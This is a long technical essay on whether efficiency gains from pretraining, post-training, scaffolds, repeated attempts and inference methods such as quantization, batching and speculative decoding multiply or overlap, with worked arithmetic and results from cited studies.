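The experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue support both sides, but for different problems. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems like those in pretraining, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range they used. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42% when the training problems were just beyond what the base model could reliably do, with 11 to 14 operations. They attribute the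 conflict in earlier studies to the choice of tasks. Researchers who tested familiar mathematics and programming saw no new ability, while those who tested unfamiliar artificial tasks did. The explanation is convincing for these small models, because their pretraining data was fully known. It is harder to check for a large model, because outsiders rarely know what its pretraining covered.

The chess experiments show both effects at the level of single moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it strengthened some wrong moves that the model already favoured. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning, and more pretraining often raised it more.

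A compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. The same reinforcement learning could give a 10x gain at pass@1 and none at pass@128. A forecaster who applies the 10x to a task where the user can check many answers would overstate the total, even if the gain stays the same from one base model to the next.

### When pretraining takes over, or goes on too long

How much post-training can add to a pretrained model depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models and estimated the scores that the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. Base models already come close to those scores on MMLU-Pro, which is largely a test of knowledge, but fall well below them on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

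The limit for mathematics also kept rising over time at the same pretraining compute, but on four other tests, limits fitted to older models still described newer ones well. The rise in mathematics could come from better post-training or from more mathematics in the pretraining text, and these records aren't enough to separate the two causes. A forecaster who credits the whole rise to post-training and also counts better pretraining data may be counting the same gain twice.

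Mid-training, an intermediate stage, makes the boundary even less clear. Developers continue next-token training but choose text close to the tasks they will later use for reinforcement learning. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, the model did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than one that got reinforcement learning alone. Researchers who compared only the base model with the finished one would attribute this entire improvement to post-training.

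Pretraining for too long can also harm later fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

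To find the cause, they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of much smaller models. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect, and with enough pretraining the damage eventually outweighed the benefit of a better base model. Smaller updates reduce the damage but also limit what the model can learn from fine-tuning.

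This goes further than overlap, because more pretraining makes the final model worse. But the decline appeared at about 3,000 tokens per parameter, roughly 150 times the usual ratio for minimizing loss on a given training budget. Developers do train small models at comparable ratios. Meta, for example, trained Llama-3-8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they did not test reinforcement learning. In the chess and mathematics experiments, longer pretraining made reinforcement learning more effective.

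### Two repairs to the same training run

Improvements within post-training can also interact. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, combined two fixes for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. Reinforcement learning on this model tended to collapse, and the fixes address different faults.

Ordinary GRPO takes the ratio between the probability the updated model gives each token and the probability given by the version that wrote the answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small update can send a token to different experts and change that ratio sharply. GSPO addresses this by calculating one ratio for the whole answer, so a single rerouted token matters much less. JITTER instead acts on the routing, keeping the model from relying too heavily on a few experts.

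On mathematics problems held back from training, JITTER combined with GSPO scored 0.508 at step 40, 0.645 at step 60 and 0.653 at step 70. JITTER alone reached 0.650. Verma concludes that repairs for different causes can stack, but a difference of 0.003 between two runs is far too small to show that. Heavy overlap would not be surprising, since both repairs prevent training from collapsing, and the second may add little if the first has already done so. Calculating the interaction also requires comparable scores for GSPO alone and for plain GRPO.

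The ranking changes completely with the metric. By the highest reward during training, GSPO alone came first with 0.617, plain GRPO came last with −0.951, and the combination was fourth out of five. The combination ranked that low partly because the log used for the ranking was damaged and ended near step 49, although the run continued to step 81.

Stopping early could also have changed the conclusion. Verma first stopped the combined run at around step 50, with a score of 0.586, because its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, had fallen below a set limit. If Verma had not resumed the run, the combination would have looked clearly worse than JITTER alone, and the obvious conclusion would have been that the repairs interfere with each other.

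### Annual rates

Most forecasts multiply a yearly rate for pretraining by a yearly rate for post-training instead of tracking individual methods. Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months for pretraining, which is 2.7x a year, or roughly 3x. An informal figure for post-training, attributed to Anthropic, is also 3x a year. The product is 9x, close to the Epoch AI post's guess of 10x a year for all training progress, including post-training.

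Other estimates of post-training's contribution differ widely. Forethought shortened its doubling time for software efficiency from 8 or 9 months to 6 months to allow for post-training. That raises the yearly rate from 2.5–2.8x to 4x, so post-training contributes only about 1.5x. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues puts post-training at 10x a year, although they warn that part of the growth comes from using more compute on the enhancements. Multiplied by 3x for pretraining, that makes 30x a year. Over three years, 4x a year compounds to 64x, while 30x a year compounds to 27,000x.

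The match between 9x and 10x is weak evidence that the two gains are independent. The 10x is a guess, and its author gives an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Dividing those limits by 9 gives an interaction ratio between 0.2 (strong overlap) and 5.6 (strong reinforcement). The same author says existing estimates don't fully capture post-training because companies publish too little about the compute they use for it.

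Growth rates can also hide overlap. Suppose overlap always halves the combined gain. If pretraining and post-training each improve 3x in a year, the total still grows 9x, because the halving applies at both the start and the end of the year. The growth rate falls only if overlap gets worse as the gains grow. For example, if the post-training gain were raised to the power of 0.6, the discount from the 2023 forecast, the total would grow 3 × 3^0.6, or 5.8x.

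Whether the rates multiply also depends on which base model the post-training rate refers to. If researchers measure each year's post-training on that year's base models, the rates multiply by definition. If they measure it on an old base model, multiplying the rates is correct only if the gain carries over to newer models. It is unclear which of these measurements an informal 3x estimate refers to.

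The two rates don't measure the same kind of performance either. The pretraining rate comes from loss, while post-training gains come from benchmarks chosen to show them. Epoch AI's post compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The difference implies progress of 2x to 5x a year. That range already includes post-training but is well below 9x, as expected, because post-training adds little on tests of knowledge.

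Finally, post-training now uses too much compute to ignore. In 2023, it usually used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. If reinforcement learning uses 28% of the total compute, as in the largest chess model, and triples the value of the pretraining compute, the overall gain is only 3 × 0.72, or about 2.2x.

A direct test would apply both last year's and this year's post-training to each year's base model. If the newer post-training has the same advantage on both base models, measured in compute, forecasters can multiply the yearly rates of improvement in pretraining and post-training. AI companies could run this test, but outsiders usually see only the two combinations that the companies release.

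## Scaffolding and extra computation at run time

Unlike post-training, a scaffold (many recent papers call it a "harness") leaves the model unchanged. A better model may need less help from a scaffold than an older one did, or it may be able to use more. Extra computation at run time also complicates the accounting because it recurs every time the system is used.

### Help that a better model no longer needs

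An engineer at Anthropic describes how parts of one scaffold became unnecessary within a few model releases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks too early as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so the scaffold periodically cleared the window and started a fresh agent with written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, and the engineer dropped the resets. The scaffold also made the model build software one feature at a time. The engineer removed that rule for Opus 4.6, which still worked coherently for over two hours. A separate agent that tested the program remained useful, but only for work near the limit of what the model could do alone.

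These observations come from a few projects, without repeated trials, but the mechanism is simple. Developers can train a model to plan, check its work and use tools. If last year's scaffold supplied a plan and this year's model plans well on its own, multiplying the two gains counts the benefit of planning twice.

However, a scaffold may remain useful to a model of a given size even after developers try to train the scaffold's procedure into it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tests one possible reason, that a model must be larger to carry out the whole procedure itself than to answer each of the scaffold's calls separately.

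A scaffold can also substitute for a larger model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an automatically built scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, above GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks. This shows the scaffold helps the small model, but testing whether the gains from scaffolding and model size overlap also requires GPT-5.4's score with the same scaffold.

Some scaffolds work only with a strong model. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A scaffold that keeps a model working for 100 steps is therefore nearly useless with the weakest of these models and very useful with the strongest, so better models and better scaffolds reinforce each other. The same applies to teams of agents that build on each other's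 work.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest use of extra computation is to attempt a problem several times and keep a correct answer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognizes a correct answer. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

log(failure) = k · log(1 − p)

If −log(1 − p) is the measure of model quality, quality and the number of attempts multiply exactly. For example, raising p from 0.2 to 0.4 makes this measure 2.29 times as large, whether the model gets one attempt or fifty. The success rates look less regular:

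| One attempt | Five attempts | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 47 |
| 40% | 92% | 52 |
| 50% | 97% | 47 |
| 75% | 99.9% | 25 |

Raising the model's success rate per attempt from 50% to 75% adds 25 percentage points with one attempt but only 3 with five, because five attempts with the original model already solve almost every task. The gains from the better model and the extra attempts still multiply when measured by the logarithm of the failure rate, but they overlap heavily when measured by the number of tasks finished.

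A different kind of overlap appears when the model can't solve some of the tasks at all. Suppose half of the tasks are impossible for it and each attempt at the other half succeeds 40% of the time. The average success rate for one attempt is 20%, as in the first row, but five attempts solve only 46% of the tasks, compared with 67% if every task had a 20% chance per attempt. No number of attempts can solve more than half. Now suppose a better model succeeds 80% of the time on the solvable half and still fails on the rest. With one attempt, the better model doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%. With five attempts, it raises the rate only from 46% to 50%. Even measured in log failure, the combined gain is 3.1x, about half the product of the separate gains (6.3x). A better model that could also solve the impossible half would add far more.

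Using the average chance of success per attempt, p, for every task overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because extra attempts are wasted on easy tasks and rarely help on the hardest ones. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) therefore give each task its own p, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With a Beta distribution that averages 0.2 but puts many tasks near zero (parameters 0.2 and 0.8), five attempts succeed only 39% of the time.

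### Several scaffolds, several models

The best evidence comes from evaluations that run several models in each of several scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

The team found a much larger interaction on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code:

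| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 lowered the score by 9 points in CORE-Agent and raised it by 36 in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run of 45 tasks, so a 9-point difference could be chance, but a 36-point difference is far too large for that. Correcting grading errors later raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hinder stronger ones. Under either explanation, a scaffold's gain measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for the next.

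*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether stronger models benefit less from scaffolding. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The study compared three scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second scaffold divided the work between a planner, a worker and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before acting. Before collecting data, Starace registered the prediction that more capable models would show smaller differences between scaffolds. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst scaffold for three Claude models, from weakest to strongest, excluding attempts affected by a software fault at the provider.

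| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Harder questions | 26 | 22 | 28 |

The prediction holds only for the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. Haiku's gap in the first row is large because its score fell to 23% with the plan-first scaffold. Much of that gap is harm that the stronger models avoided, so even this row doesn't show that the weakest model gained most from scaffolding.

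Two features of the experiment probably affect the size of the gaps. ReAct came with a different set of web tools from the other two scaffolds, so comparisons with it reflect differences in tools as well as structure. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made external planning more valuable than in normal use. The gaps on the harder questions were smaller for the two models from other companies, at 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

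In software engineering, the differences between scaffolds have mostly shrunk. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. Depending on the scaffold, scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The negative logarithm of the failure rate is 1.9 times as high with the best scaffold as with the worst for GPT-4o, but only 1.1 times as high for the Opus models, so the 100% ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain the narrower range. However, the figures come from different groups, and most scores of this kind come from single runs.

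Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, supplied the missing control by also repeating runs with nothing changed. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed, whether they switched scaffolds or reran the same one. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every scaffold.

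Some pairings of model and scaffold showed larger effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on a larger set of tasks, probably because some of the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

METR (2026) also found little difference between scaffolds when it measured time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. It resampled its results many times to allow for chance, and Claude Code did better than ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the resamples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex did better than Triframe, a METR scaffold that proposes and rates several actions before each step, in only 14.5% of resamples. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed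 its result.

These coding comparisons are all between working scaffolds. Without a scaffold, a model cannot open or edit the files, so some scaffold is essential even where a better one adds little.

The gain from a better scaffold has therefore shrunk across model generations on standard coding tasks, but held up on GAIA's harder questions and grown on CORE-Bench. More recent tests show no sign that it has disappeared. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that control procedures written for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, still improve GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither scaffold was consistently better. These results don't support forecasts that apply one scaffold multiplier to every model and task.

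### Combining run-time methods

A user can combine a scaffold with longer reasoning, several agents and repeated attempts. The evidence that such gains multiply is weak. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort within the same scaffold left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 cases. Liu and Han found that turning off one Qwen model's reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds. This would fit an overlap between built-in reasoning and the structure that fuller scaffolds supply, though the 11-point drop amounts to only five tasks.

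Liu and Han also removed parts of Claude Code one at a time. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line changed Opus 5's score by at most one task. Both may still be useful, because a model can edit files from a command line, and each tool may substitute for the other.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, giving teams of agents and single agents the same total number of reasoning rounds. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator dividing up the work averaged 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every team design did worse than a single agent, which scored 57%, and the worst design scored 17%. Financial analysis can be divided into separate enquiries, while each step of the planning task depends on the one before.

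Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A better model would then make the scaffold less useful, but the threshold is only a rough guide. On a set of command-line tasks, single agents scored 34%, well below the threshold, yet a coordinated team did 19% worse. Adding interaction terms to the statistical model raised the share of variation it predicted in held-out cases only from 35.8% to 37.3%.

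Scaffold improvements can also reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a case in which an optimized scaffold raised the success rate for single attempts but made the agent less able to solve harder problems than it was with the original scaffold. The average p then rises, but more tasks move towards the group that no number of attempts will solve.

### Trading training compute for run-time compute

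Work from 2024, notably by Snell and colleagues, showed that a small model with many attempts could match a larger model, but it took the trained models as given. Roberts and colleagues went further and asked which model a developer should train in the first place. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for each token it generates. With a fixed run-time budget C_run per token of output, it can make

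k = C_run / (2N)

attempts in parallel. A smaller model therefore gets more attempts, but each is less likely to succeed. Their first version of the law adds a term for attempts to the usual scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. The law was fitted to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The best choice was consistently a much smaller model, trained on far more text, than would be best for a single attempt.

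They checked this with real models. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time with about 27 attempts. With the same training compute and run-time budget, the best model with a conventional ratio of training tokens to parameters had 455 million parameters and succeeded 27.3% of the time with about two attempts. The small model had seen about 3,100 tokens per parameter, roughly where Springer and colleagues found that pretraining began to harm fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the best model size only slightly back towards larger models.

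In this law, extra attempts lower L by the same amount for every model. Like other additive reductions in loss, they are equivalent to a larger increase in training compute for a better model, so they reinforce better pretraining. The formula assumes that the reduction doesn't depend on the model, but a comparison with a second version gives this assumption some support. The second version predicts success rates directly and lets model quality change the benefit of attempts. On heavily trained models that neither version had been fitted to, the first was off by 2.8% and the second by 8.4%.

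The results come from models hundreds of times smaller than those in commercial use, tested on simple questions, with success defined as getting at least one attempt right. That is realistic for code with good tests, but 27 guesses at a missing word are of little use to someone who can't tell which is correct. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a learned reward function picks the answer. In this model, extra attempts are more worthwhile than extra training data when the reward function is good and the task is fairly easy, but this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

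### Counting the cost

A compute-equivalent gain compares only training compute, not the compute used to run the system. This omission matters little when an improvement leaves running compute unchanged, but Davidson and colleagues found that some enhancements increased it by up to about a hundredfold.

Suppose a scaffold improves a model as much as 10 times the training compute would, but uses 100 times as much compute at run time. If training the model takes T compute and all its use without the scaffold takes R, the total with the scaffold is T + 100R. Matching that performance by training alone would take 10T of training compute. If model size and data grow equally, the model would be about 3.2 times as large, so its use would take about 3.2R, for a total of 10T + 3.2R.

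| Ordinary use (R) | With the scaffold | With more training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of T | 2T | 10T |
| 9.3% of T | 10.3T | 10.3T |
| Equal to T | 101T | 13.2T |

Whether the "10x" scaffold saves compute depends on how much people use the model. It cuts total compute fivefold for a rarely used model, but needs almost eight times as much compute as the alternative for a heavily used one.

Another way to measure the true efficiency gain is to give the plain model the same run-time compute. A scaffold that raises success from 20% to 67% does as well as five independent attempts by the plain model with a perfect checker. The scaffold is 1.67 times as efficient as repeated attempts if it uses three times the compute of one attempt, but half as efficient if it uses ten times, even though it scores much higher than a single attempt.

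Few evaluations make this comparison. The Anthropic engineer asked both a single agent and the full scaffold to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program made games that did not respond to the controls, while the scaffold's program made a playable game. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much, so a fair test would give the single agent about 20 attempts, or a budget 20 times as large.

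Other scaffolds cost more to run without a clear benefit. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of up to 40x in tokens used per solved task, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points.

A scaffold can also improve efficiency. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, running Opus 4.5 on all the tasks cost $87 in Claude Code and at least $153 in CORE-Agent, before any discount for reused text. Opus 4.5 also solved nearly twice as many tasks in Claude Code. On GAIA's harder questions, Starace found that ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the plan-first scaffold averaged 6.4. For Gemini, the plan-first scaffold was the cheapest per correct answer and the most accurate.

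Effective compute already includes the chips that run the extra attempts, as part of physical computing power. A forecaster who also multiplies the whole gain from those attempts into software efficiency counts the same chips twice. Only the improvement at a fixed run-time budget belongs in the software term. That improvement still depends on running costs, because a method that halves the cost of running a model doubles the number of attempts the same budget buys.

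## Methods for making models cheaper to run

Developers usually combine several methods to cut the cost of running a trained model. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning removes the parameters that matter least or sets them to zero, which makes the model "sparse". Distillation trains a model to imitate a larger one. Cache compression shrinks the key-value cache, usually by quantizing it. In speculative decoding, a small draft model generates several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Batching processes many users' requests together, so the chip loads the model's parameters once for all of them.

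These methods interact through running time and memory, and also through quality, because most of them make the model slightly worse. If two methods together reduce quality more than expected, a developer can't use both at full strength, so the combined gain at a fixed quality is smaller than expected.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one part of the work takes a fraction p of the running time, and a method makes that part g times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/g, so

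speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/g)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. However large g becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

The table uses an example model that spends 60% of its time on weights, 30% on the cache and 10% on everything else. It gives the time for each part, out of an original total of 100.

| Improvement | Weights | Cache | Rest | Total | Speedup |
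|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1x |
| Weights 4x | 15 | 30 | 10 | 55 | 1.82x |
| Weights 2x | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 1.43x |
| Cache 3x | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 1.25x |
| Weights 4x, cache 3x | 15 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 2.86x |
| Weights 4x and 2x | 7.5 | 30 | 10 | 47.5 | 2.11x |

Together, the two methods give a speedup of 2.86x. This is far below the 12x obtained by multiplying the advertised gains on weights and cache, but above the 2.27x obtained by multiplying the measured overall speedups (1.82 × 1.25). The methods reinforce each other because reducing the time spent on weights raises the cache's share of the remaining time from 30% to about 55%, so the same cache improvement gives a 1.57x speedup instead of 1.25x.

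Two improvements to the same part combine to give less than the product of their separate overall gains, because the first shrinks the part that the second acts on. Improving weights by 4x gives an overall gain of 1.82x, and improving them by 2x gives 1.43x. The product of these gains is 2.60x, but the two improvements together give only 2.11x.

Both patterns hold in general. If two methods save fractions s₁ and s₂ of the original time on different parts, the combined speedup exceeds the product by a factor of

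1 + s₁s₂ / (1 − s₁ − s₂)

which is always above 1. If instead they speed up the same part by g and h, the remaining time is longer than the product predicts by

p(1 − p)(1 − 1/g)(1 − 1/h)

which is positive unless that part is the whole job. Only when p is 1 do the two gains multiply exactly.

### Savings on different parts of a start-up

Ding and colleagues made four successive changes that cut the start-up time of one recommendation model's training job at Meta from 31.8 minutes to 30.2, 25.4, 23.1 and finally 18.6. They describe the savings as additive because each technique removes a different segment of the start-up. If each change saved the same number of minutes by itself, the four separate speedups would multiply to 1.56x. The actual speedup is 1.71x, so the product is too low, as in the weights-and-cache example.

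These savings, like those in any cumulative list, would add up to the total even if the changes depended on one another, and Ding and colleagues did not test for this by removing the changes one at a time. At least two of the changes, running steps side by side and compiling faster, overlap in the minutes they save, as in the earlier example of the 14-minute start.

Amdahl's ceiling also applies to the whole job. In one typical job, productive training took 90 of 151.5 minutes, so removing all the other steps could make it at most 1.68x as fast. Start-up savings count more than once, because a job repeats much of its start-up after every failure. With two failures, each minute saved at start-up can save up to three minutes in total. If restarts are included, faster start-up accounts for up to 24.8% of the time saved across six models, compared with 8% if only the first start counts.

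### Competing for idle computing capacity

Batching, speculative decoding and 4-bit weights can each change how much the others help, because a chip has limited idle computing capacity. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, since it treats the speedup of each part as fixed.

To generate one token, a chip has to load every weight from memory but performs only about two operations with each. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits takes up 16 gigabytes. A chip that reads 2 terabytes and performs 300 trillion operations per second, roughly like Nvidia's A100, needs 8 milliseconds to load the weights and 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It could do the arithmetic for about 150 tokens in the time it takes to load the weights once.

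Batching fills this idle capacity with other users' tokens, and speculative decoding fills it with draft tokens. If the model checks three draft tokens for each user as well as producing the next token, about 38 users fill all 150 places. With more users than that, checking drafts takes time the chip could have spent on other users, and the time spent on rejected drafts is wasted.

*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how batching changes the speedup from speculative decoding in vLLM, widely used software for serving models. The paper tested EAGLE, which drafts tokens with a small extra layer instead of a separate model. On school mathematics problems, EAGLE made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1.73x as fast with one request at a time, but only 1.21x as fast with 128. The interaction between batching and speculation is therefore 1.21/1.73, or 0.70. On chat, a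 batch of 32 reduced the speedup from 1.68x to 1.61x for the same model and from 1.96x to 1.72x for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Speculative decoding and batching can overlap enough to cancel the gain from speculation. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that EAGLE-3, a later version of the speculative decoding method EAGLE, sped up a coding agent by more than 2.5x when it handled one request at a time, but was slower than ordinary decoding when the maximum batch size exceeded 32.

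However, *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gained more from speculation in large batches than in small ones. This may be because each request has its own cache, which the chip can't share across users as it shares the weights. With long texts, the chip may still spend most of its time waiting for memory, even in a large batch.

According to *SPEED-Bench* (2026), mixture-of-experts models can also be expected to leave some capacity idle, because each token uses only a few experts. But draft tokens may need different experts, which the chip must also load. Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, gained less from speculative decoding as batches grew.

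### Speculation with quantized models

Quantization leaves less idle capacity for speculation if it speeds up loading the weights but not the arithmetic. In the example above, 4-bit weights load in 2 milliseconds, enough time to process only about 38 tokens. The table shows what happens when the model checks a draft of 60 tokens. Loading and arithmetic happen at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. The 8-bit method also does its arithmetic in 8 bits, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic the 4-bit method uses.

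| Format | Loading the weights | Arithmetic for 60 tokens | Checking time relative to a normal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 ms | 3.2 ms | 1.0x |
| 8-bit | 4 ms | 1.6 ms | 1.0x |
| 4-bit | 2 ms | 3.2 ms | 1.6x |

Measurements by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, show the same pattern. For Llama-3-8B on an A100, checking a 60-token draft took less than 1.2 times as long as a normal step at 16 and 8 bits, but 1.8 times as long with 4-bit weights. The speedup from speculation is

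accepted tokens × normal step / (drafting time + checking time)

Suppose drafting takes 2.4 milliseconds and the model accepts four tokens per round. Without speculation, four tokens take 32 milliseconds at 16 bits and 8 at 4 bits. With speculation, they take 10.4 and 5.6. Speculation alone gives a 3.1x speedup and quantization alone gives 4x. Multiplied, these would give 12.3x, but together the methods give only 5.7x, because quantization doesn't speed up drafting and speeds up the check less than a normal step.

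Better settings recover some of the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that halving the draft made speculation less effective for the 16-bit model but more effective for the 4-bit one. They also changed the method, because their drafts contained many alternative continuations and took a lot of computation to check. In the new version, a small model first reduces the alternatives to a single sequence, which the large model then checks. For a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters, this gave a speedup of 2.78x and was 1.31 times as fast as the original method. The benefit of combining methods also depends on the hardware. On an RTX 3090, a consumer chip, using the original method with a 4-bit 8-billion-parameter model was no faster than using the better of speculation and 4-bit quantization alone.

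Quantization doesn't seem to make the drafts much less accurate. *SpecKV* (Shukla, 2026) used a 1-billion-parameter draft model and a 3-billion-parameter main model, and found average acceptance rates of 0.70 at 16 bits, 0.69 at 8 and 0.70 at 4. The best draft length was 2 or 4 tokens at 16 bits, 6 or 8 at 8 bits, and 4 or 6 at 4 bits.

These longer drafts seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' advice to shorten them, but quantization made the model slower in Shukla's software. On programming tasks, the model produced 64.7 tokens per second at 16 bits, 33.0 at 8 bits and 48.9 at 4 bits, even with the best draft length for each. When each step is slower, it is more worthwhile to get extra tokens from it. The test used only 20 prompts, but it shows that the best draft length depends on how the software implements quantization.

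The software can also remove the benefit of speculation. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) tested a quantized 7-billion-parameter model on Apple hardware, where checking five tokens took 165 milliseconds, nearly four times as long as generating one. Below a certain number of tokens, the software reloaded the weights for each token, so speculation halved the model's speed. Checking 9 to 13 tokens took only about 141 milliseconds, because the software used a different routine that loads the weights once.

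Of the formats tested, 8-bit quantization combines best with speculation, because it reduces both loading and arithmetic. *Quasar* (2026) checks drafts with an 8-bit version of the model, which halves the data the chip has to load. Zhang and colleagues' measurements support this pairing, since the gain from speculation dropped sharply only for the models with 4-bit weights.

### Whether the errors add up

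*Effective Interplay Between Sparsity and Quantization* (Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that combining two compression methods can cause a larger error than the sum of the errors each causes alone. Developers often assume that the separate errors simply add up.

A simplified case shows where the extra error comes from. A network repeatedly multiplies inputs x by weights w. Suppose quantization changes an input to x − u, and pruning changes a weight to w − v. The product becomes

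(x − u)(w − v) = xw − xv − uw + uv

Pruning alone causes an error of xv and quantization alone causes an error of uw. Together they cause an error of xv + uw − uv. The last term can have either sign, so the combined error can be larger or smaller than the sum of the two separate errors.

The order of quantization and pruning also matters. Suppose quantization rounds weights of 3.4 and 2.6 to 3. A pruning method that removes the smallest weights may then remove the more important 3.4, because the two are now equal. Pruning first removes the 2.6. It also keeps the largest weight in each block, which sets the rounding scale, so the surviving weights are rounded the same way as without pruning. Harma and colleagues prove that with this order, the error in the weights themselves never exceeds the sum of the separate errors. The combined error can still exceed that sum when the network multiplies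 the weights by rounded inputs.

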